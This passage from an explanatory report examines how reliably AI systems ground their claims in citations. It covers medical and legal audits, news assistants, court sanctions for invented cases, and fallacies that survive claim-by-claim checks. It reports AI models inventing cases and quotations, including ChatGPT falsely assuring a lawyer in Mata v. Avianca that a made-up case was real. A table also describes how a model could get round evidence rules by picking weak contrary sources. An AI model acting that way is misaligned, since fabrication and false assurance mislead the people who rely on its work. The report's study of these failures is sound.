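The figures for statements and for whole answers also show that unsupported statements tend to cluster in the same answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 34% of three-statement answers would be fully supported, and fewer of the longer ones. About half of the answers were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer should therefore be more suspicious of the rest.

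The automated grader is one source of uncertainty. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the grader agreed with doctors 88% of the time. If the other 12% were all grader mistakes in the same direction, the true share of unsupported statements could be as low as 18%, which is still substantial for medical advice, or as high as 42%.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether a source that supports a claim is also adequate for the reader's purpose. The answer depends on the study's design, date and population. A trial in healthy adults might fully support a statement about a drug's safety, so SourceCheckup would pass the citation, but the trial could still be a poor guide for a pregnant patient.

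Legal research tools illustrate the difference between citing real sources and citing sources that support a claim, because their makers advertised that the citations were real. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, meaning that the model would not make them up. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; journal version 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested this promise by putting more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. They counted a response as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support what it said.

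The legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their responses, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. They search real legal documents before answering, which reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them. The rate counts both false and unsupported statements, so it doesn't show how often a lawyer would have found a mismatch between the claim and the cited case by opening the case. The questions were also deliberately varied, and some had false premises, so the rate may differ in ordinary legal work.

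Deep research agents search the web for several minutes and then write a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews two benchmarks for these agents. DRBench has 100 doctorate-level research tasks and checks whether each cited page supports the claim. The share of citations that passed ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. DRACO has 100 tasks based on requests people made to the search company Perplexity. The best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

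DRBench measures how often the cited page supports the claim, while DRACO scores reports against a list of criteria for each task, so 94% on DRBench doesn't contradict 65% on DRACO. Even at 94%, a report with 40 cited claims would contain two or three unsupported ones, and at 78% it would contain about nine, with nothing to show the reader which they are. The paper also notes that benchmarks like these don't check whether the cited addresses exist, which is what the paper itself studied.

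In the *BizSage* audit, about 40% of the real works that InternAgent-1.5 cited came from fields unrelated to the topic. Checking only that the references exist would not have caught any of them.

### Audits of claims with no source

An audit can easily miss claims that have no source, even though they are easy to see. Several systems in the *BizSage* comparison produced no citations, so a careless summary could list them as having no invented citations.

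The largest audit that covers missing sources is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages and rated more than 3,000 answers.

The EBU (2025) found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31% of answers the sourcing was at fault, meaning that attribution was missing, misleading or incorrect. Major errors of accuracy affected 20%, and some answers had both faults.

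According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. The overall rate was 31%, which doesn't match any one assistant's rate. If the four supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

The sourcing figure combines claims that had no source with claims that had the wrong one, and these need different remedies. Requiring a citation for every claim would fix the missing sources, but might give some of those claims the wrong source, since a model that must cite something can attach whatever looks closest.

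Journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents their own outlet's reporting, which a language model acting as a grader might miss. But they also have an interest in how assistants treat their work, and raters in different countries may have applied the word "significant" differently. The study also tested assistants as they were in 2025, and they have changed since. ASIS International, a security trade body, reports that a BBC study in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, compared with 37% in the later study.

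### Court filings with invented authorities

Courts examine citations more thoroughly than most readers do. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check every case, and the judge's decision is usually public.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) counted 712 entries in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

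The total is still growing, but new cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He credits better models and tools. Adding these to the 712 from December makes 2,102, so roughly 230 of the current entries probably date from before 2026 and were added late. The latest quarters will probably gain late entries too, so some of the fall may disappear.

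Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so the database can't give a failure rate. It includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's order of June 2023, one of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and another signed the filing without checking the cases. The airline's lawyers replied that they couldn't find several of them. When the judge demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers filed purported extracts, which ChatGPT had also made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its assurance that it was. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's statement that "a fake opinion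 is not 'existing law'". The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Looking up the citations would have exposed these invented cases in minutes, if the lookup compared case names as well as volume and page numbers. ChatGPT gave one invented case the volume and page number of a real, unrelated decision. The Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, offers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records. Hicks stresses that the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

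Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in court filings. To show how many errors a lookup would miss, the table combines figures from that analysis with what each check can detect.

| Error | Share of errors | Looking up the case | Matching the quotation | Reading the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Catches it | Catches it if the filing quotes the case | Nothing to read |
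| The case is real but the quotation is not | 20% | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The filing misdescribes a real case | 26% | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

Lookups would therefore have missed nearly half of these errors. They would have flagged a larger share of the filings, because a filing with several errors often includes at least one invented case. Charlotin's database lists the kinds of error the court found for 48 of its fifty most recent decisions as of early May 2026. Of those 48, 40 involve at least one invented case, six involve only false quotations or misdescribed cases, and two involve invented exhibits or legal rules, which a search for cases wouldn't find.

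But a lookup can flag a filing without catching all its errors. In 14 of the 40 decisions with invented cases, the court also found false quotations or misdescribed cases. A lawyer who ran a lookup and deleted the invented cases would have left those errors in place. Courts probably also miss more of the subtler errors, since a clerk can discover that a case doesn't exist without reading any opinions. The real share that a lookup misses may therefore be higher than these figures suggest.

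*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery issued an opinion on sanctions in November 2026. A lawyer had partially corrected a brief by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations, but had kept the false statements of law. A check that matches only marked quotations would have rejected the first version and passed the second, although the second was no more accurate.

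Lawyers can't rely on specialist software to prevent false citations. Charlotin's database names a LexisNexis product as the AI tool in two decisions from late April 2026. One involved seven invented cases, and the other involved three. The database names CoCounsel, another legal research tool, in a third decision, which involved one invented case and one misdescribed case. The entries don't establish that these tools invented the cases, since a lawyer may have used more than one tool.

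### What courts now require

Judge Castel relied on lawyers' existing duty to check what they sign. Some courts have since spelled out what to check. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida now requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement clearly covers a wrong page number or a false quotation, but whether it also covers a real case cited for a point it doesn't make depends on how judges interpret it.

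Courts differ widely in how they respond to a breach, and many only issue a warning. According to Legal Reader, recorded fines total more than $1.15 million. Some other responses resemble how a grounding pipeline handles a claim that fails. In a spring 2026 decision in Charlotin's database, a New York court allowed a litigant to refile. A tribunal in British Columbia ignored the argument that rested on an invented case, and an Iowa appeal court treated issues as abandoned because the litigant cited no valid authority for them. A Québec court went further and annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities.

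These measures all enforce grounding. In April 2026, a federal court in Maryland also imposed page limits, in addition to giving a warning, after it found an invented case in a filing by people representing themselves.

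## Faults of reasoning that remain when every claim is cited

A lawyer who cites only real cases, quotes them exactly and describes them fairly can still draw a conclusion they don't justify, and so can the councillor's model. Suppose she limits it to three claims, and a pipeline confirms that each one has a real source, an accurate quote and a passage that supports it in context. The cities and figures below are invented.

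| Claim | Quotation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In Norwick, bus journey times fell by 20 per cent in the two years after the congestion charge began. | "Journey times fell by 20 per cent in the two years after the charge began." | Norwick's transport report |
| 2. Of the ten cities where buses sped up most, eight had a congestion charge. | "Eight of the ten most improved cities had a congestion charge." | A survey of 50 cities |
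| 3. Buses here take 40 per cent longer to cross the centre at rush hour than at midday. | "Crossing the centre takes 40 per cent longer at rush hour than at midday." | The local bus company's annual report |

The model concludes that a congestion charge would shorten bus journeys in her city by about a fifth. This doesn't follow, for four reasons.

### Four faults in three true claims

The first claim relies on selected evidence. Suppose five cities have published studies of bus times before and after a charge. Times fell by 20% in Norwick and 3% in another city, stayed the same in a third, and rose by 2% and 6% in the other two, for an average fall of 3%. The model cited only Norwick. The claim passes the support check, which compares it only with the Norwick report. It also passes the claim limit because it counts as only one claim.

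The first claim could also lead a reader to mistake correlation for cause. Norwick opened new bus lanes in the same month as the charge. A neighbouring city opened similar lanes without a charge, and its bus times fell by 18%, so the charge may explain only two of Norwick's 20 points. The claim is still true, because it states only that one thing happened after the other. The cause first appears in the conclusion, which is a prediction with no source to check. Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim itself. Adding the bus lanes leaves the first claim true, so their test would not flag the omission.

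The second claim omits the base rate, which here is the share of all the surveyed cities that had a charge. Of the 50 cities, 40 had one. Eight of those 40 reached the top ten, as did two of the ten cities without a charge. That is 20% of each group, so cities with a charge were no more likely to reach the top ten. The claim still passes because "eight of the ten" appears in the survey, and the limit of three claims leaves the model no room to add the base rate.

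The third claim supports a charge only if cars cause the rush-hour delay, a premise the model never states. Perhaps most of the delay comes from passengers queueing to pay the bus driver in cash. A charge would then do little, and could lengthen the queues by moving people from cars to buses. A splitter can't extract an unstated premise, and a grader can't check it. Leaving it out also means one fewer claim counts against the limit.

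*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because a reader infers more than the premises support. The survey adds that splitting a text into claims may keep each one true but lose what they implied together.

### Detecting fallacies

Fallacy detectors examine the step from reasons to conclusion, which claim-by-claim checks skip. The Touché contests added a fallacy detection task in 2026, in which systems classified arguments from Reddit comments as fallacious or not and named the type of fallacy (Touché, *Fallacy Detection 2026*, 2026). The organisers chose sound arguments that resemble fallacies, such as legitimate appeals to experts, so a system couldn't succeed by flagging every mention of an expert.

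Each comment comes in two versions. The base version adds enough context from the thread for the comment to make sense alone. The enhanced version is the comment rewritten with knowledge of the right answer. In one example, someone dismisses Hondas after trouble with two cars, and in the enhanced version he adds that the two cars are all the proof anyone needs.

In Touché (2026), the best system on the base version had a macro-F1 of 0.807. It missed 22% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments. The best score on the enhanced version was 0.957, but a simple method based on word frequencies reached 0.884, so much of the answer can be predicted from the rewritten wording. The base score is therefore a better guide to real arguments.

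Even the base score would look worse in practice, because about half of the test arguments were fallacious. Suppose only one in ten of the arguments the councillor reads is fallacious. Out of 100 arguments, the best system would flag about 8 of the 10 fallacious ones and 15 of the 90 sound ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false. Quoting the system's accuracy without this calculation omits a base rate, as the model did in its second claim.

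The contest covered eight types of fallacy: appeals to authority, popularity, nature and tradition; false choices between two options; slippery slopes; dismissing a problem because worse ones exist; and hasty generalisation. Only hasty generalisation is close to any of the councillor's four faults, but the Honda owner tells readers how few cars he is judging by, whereas the model cites Norwick without mentioning the other four cities. A detector that reads only the argument has no information about those cities.

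Many detectors also flag sound arguments as fallacious. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested detectors on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them sound. A detector trained on a standard set of news comments flagged 64% of the sound ones. Singh then added 703 pairs of arguments to its training, each made up of a sound argument and a similar-looking fallacious one. In one pair, the sound argument describes a plant that dies after two weeks without sunlight, and the fallacious one describes a plant that dies shortly after somebody plays rock music, "so the music must have killed it". The detector trained with these pairs flagged 26.7% of the sound arguments.

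The plant example contains the same error as the inference that Norwick's charge made its buses faster. The person with the plant states the bad inference outright, while the text from the councillor's model includes only the timing, so the reader has to infer the cause.

The accuracy of fallacy detectors built from general language models depends heavily on the prompt. Two Llama models that Singh tested flagged 54% to 74% of sound arguments when the prompt only asked whether there was a logical fallacy, and did much better with carefully designed prompts. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) also found that language models tend to report fallacies that aren't there, and that reasoning models often do this more than others.

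Fallacies are hard to detect partly because people disagree about what counts as one. In *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2026) scored systems for Italian social media posts against two answer keys, treating both as equally valid. Fallacies in political debates seem especially hard to detect. The best text-only system in *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (2025) reached an F1 of only 0.34 on this task.

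Letting a fallacy detector consider the other side sometimes helps. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) added counterarguments, explanations and the arguer's goals to the prompt. The largest gain in F1 was 0.60, for models without extra training. The organisers of Touché (2026) entered a system, listed in the programme as "The Court of Fallacies", in which language models acted as opposing advocates. It scored 0.704 on the base version, below the 0.737 of a much smaller model trained for the task.

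### Critical questions

Another method is to ask questions about an argument instead of giving a verdict. Argumentation theorists sort everyday arguments into *schemes*, such as argument from expert opinion or argument from analogy. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) explains that each scheme has its own set of *critical questions*, which expose the argument's assumptions and test its inferences.

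The councillor's model uses a scheme called argument from positive consequences, which recommends an action because it will plausibly lead to good consequences. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) lists three questions for this scheme. Are the good consequences likely to occur? Could bad ones outweigh them? Is there good reason to call the consequences good?

In the councillor's case, the first question is whether a charge is likely to shorten bus journeys in her city. To answer it, she would have to find out what else changed in Norwick and what slows the buses in her own city, which would lead her to the bus lanes and the cash queues. The question is less likely to lead her to the base rate or the other four cities. The second question covers harms missing from the three claims, such as lost trade for shops. The argument is also an analogy, because the model predicts the result in her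 city from the result in Norwick, so she should ask whether the two cities are alike in the ways that matter.

Template questions like these are easy to produce but vague. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest in which 13 teams built systems to write more specific ones. Each system read a contribution to a debate and wrote three questions about it. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge one of the speaker's arguments. Journalists who specialise in misinformation had already labelled a stock of questions this way. Software gave new questions the label of their closest match in the stock, and the organisers judged those without a close match by hand.

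The winning system had GPT-4o write eight questions, half of them based on schemes, and then choose three. Of the chosen questions, 67.6% were useful, compared with 44.1% and 52.9% for the organisers' two baselines. The other third would have wasted the reader's time. The differences between the top teams are also uncertain, because the test had only 34 texts with three questions each. The winner's lead of about five percentage points over the second team amounts to five questions.

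Three of the four best teams used schemes, but several teams found that schemes made the questions more alike or more formulaic. Some errors came from missing context. In one short extract, Hillary Clinton says she did not support an unnamed agreement once its terms were clear, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. In another, the presenter accuses Donald Trump of lying, and many systems wrote questions for Trump instead of testing the presenter's accusation. A separate check is needed to catch questions that rest on invented details.

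The contest measured whether each question could weaken an argument, but not how often a set of three included the most damaging one, which matters more to a reader with little time. All the texts were by people and came from presidential debates, a BBC radio programme and online discussions. The teams used models available in early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Debating the evidence

A model answering a critical question may misread the evidence it has. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a system built to reduce such mistakes in fact-checking. The paper begins with an error by an earlier system, which rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. It relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although it had also retrieved a newer source that gave 52%.

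In DebateCV, one model defends the claim and another attacks it, both using the same documents. After each round, a third model, the moderator, summarises the arguments and either continues the debate or gives a verdict.

He et al. name three errors that the debate exposes. The first is misinterpreting the claim or the evidence. For example, a single model reported conflicting evidence on whether the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, because some sources gave 27 October, the day she took office. The second is undervaluing direct evidence. A single model accepted the claim that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for babies born alive, because legislators had rejected an amendment to add this requirement. It overlooked the wording of the Act, which already included it. The third is relying too much on indirect evidence. A single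 model rejected the claim that the premier of Victoria had sold water rights to China, because the premier had said he would not change his approach to China. The right verdict was that there wasn't enough evidence either way.

The third error resembles the missing premise in the councillor's case, because the model treats a fact as settling a question when the fact is only related to it. But He and colleagues illustrate each of the three errors with a single claim and don't count how often it occurs. They report overall accuracy on 500 claims that human fact-checkers had labelled. In the table, "chosen evidence" is the evidence that those fact-checkers used, and "retrieved evidence" is what an automatic search found.

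| System | Chosen evidence | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o model | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Three GPT-4o models voting | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o models cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate with a GPT-4o moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| One Llama 3.1 model, trained on the task | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate with a Llama 3.1 moderator, trained on debates | 83.4% | 72.0% |

Debate beat a single model in each comparison, but models that cooperated did almost as well as models that argued, so discussion between several models may explain most of the gain. The comparison slightly understates how well debate performs, because the debaters ran on GPT-4o mini, a weaker model. Among the trained systems, debate led by 3.0 and 1.8 points, or 15 and 9 claims out of 500. The best version still misjudged 17% of the claims with chosen evidence and 28% with retrieved evidence.

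The quality of the evidence mattered more than the debate. The best version lost 11 points when it had to use retrieved evidence, several times what it gained by debating. DebateCV doesn't search for contrary evidence, and He and colleagues leave retrieval to future work. If DebateCV were given the Norwick report and none of the other four studies, the opposing debater could question the inference but couldn't point out that bus times had risen elsewhere. He and colleagues mention an earlier system that searches separately for evidence on each side, which would suit the councillor's problem better.

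One of DebateCV's possible verdicts is "Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking". Its Llama moderator wrongly gave this verdict at a rate of 26.2% without training and 1.5% with it. But a system that never gave the verdict would have a rate of zero. These rates don't show the share of cherry-picked claims that the system caught, which would be more useful to the councillor.

### Arguments that models write

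These detectors, questions and debates were all tested on what people said or wrote. Studies of model-written arguments mostly measure how often faults occur, and those faults are often cruder than the councillor's four.

In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark on fallacies, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 wrote arguments for assigned positions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each argument was logically sound. When the position was false, Gemini accepted only 24.59% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9.02% of GPT-4's. This suggests that checking the inference could expose many arguments for false conclusions. However, the benchmark counts made-up evidence as a fault, which grounding would remove, so these rates don't show how often the models would argue badly from verified quotes. Gemini may also have rejected some arguments because their conclusions were false, not because the reasoning was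 faulty.

Models also make formal errors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models logic problems based on a theory of the mistakes people make. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct, and individual models ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%. A model's general strength, measured by head-to-head ratings, didn't predict its score. The problems were designed to trip people up, so models go wrong less often in ordinary arguments than these scores suggest.

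*DeflectBench* (2026) tested four newer models for whataboutism, personal attacks and red herrings. It ran 1,200 combinations of a claim and a prompt five times on each model. GPT-5.5 refused all five times in 48% of the combinations and Claude Opus 4.7 in 40%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 never did.

The benchmark also reports *fallacy density*, the number of these three types present per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). This measure penalises short answers. A 65-token reply, Grok's average length, scores 1.5 if it contains one type, while a 493-token reply, Claude's average, scores 0.6 even if it contains all three. A model could therefore score worse under a word limit even if its reasoning were no worse.

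An argument that is true but selective is harder to score because each statement in it is correct. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes a test that simulates conversations between users and models and sorts the replies into fully truthful, partially truthful (for instance through omission) and false. The model's case for a charge would count as partially truthful.

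Two studies of human messages suggest that category is hard to detect. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of how misleading 2,159 claims were with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At the chosen cut-off, the model marked 92% of the false or mostly false claims as misleading, but also 48% of the true or mostly true ones. Some of those true claims may really be misleading, since two thirds of them were only "mostly true". We can't tell from the verdicts which of them the model was right to mark, because the verdicts only record how true a claim is.

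*RCMN* (2026) asked models to explain how public messages mislead, giving them only the claim and its context. The models could often tell what readers were likely to conclude and what the sender intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it did so by omitting information. A fallacy detector would have the same difficulty with the four missing cities.

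### An opponent, a wider search or a stricter rule

The case for an opponent is that the missing facts (the other four studies, the bus lanes, the 40 cities and the cash queues) all lie outside the three claims. Somebody has to look for them, and an opponent trying to defeat the argument has a reason to. Opponents could do this in the experiments with judges because they could read the whole story. On a public question, an opponent has to do its own search, because it can't cite a study that nobody has retrieved.

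A defender of evidence rules can reply that stricter rules would catch some of these faults without an opponent. The table applies one such rule to each fault.

| Fault | Stricter rule | Effect on the councillor's case | How a model could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Cite the strongest contrary source | The model must cite the city where bus times rose by 6% | Choose a weak contrary source |
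| Correlation to cause | State every causal step as a claim with its own source | "The charge caused the fall" fails, because the report gives only the timing | Leave the reader to infer the cause |
| Omitted base rate | Give the comparison figure with every share | The model must add that 40 of the 50 cities had a charge | Choose a flattering comparison |
| Missing premise | State and support each premise the conclusion needs | The model must find evidence that cars cause the delay | Omit a premise that nobody thinks to ask for |

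The rule about base rates is the easiest to enforce because software can check figures. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims mechanically against companies' filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A similar program could compare 8 out of 40 with 2 out of 10, if someone has decided which figures to compare.

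The rule about contrary sources is the most valuable, because readers can't detect selective use of evidence from the argument alone. But it asks a model arguing for one side to choose the evidence against its own side. The model could cite the city where times rose by 2% instead of the one where they rose by 6%, and a quotation checker would accept either. A second model, told to find the best evidence against a charge, could choose the contrary source instead. That model would effectively be an opponent, although it would need to supply only one source and wouldn't have to debate.

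The rules also conflict with a limit of three claims. Repairing the case would take up to four more claims: the contrary study, the cause of Norwick's fall, the number of cities with a charge, and the reason local buses are slow. Under a strict limit, the model would have to drop some of these or some of its original claims. The councillor could apply the limit only to claims in favour of the charge and let the model add whatever the other rules require. Seven claims would fit easily into her half hour.
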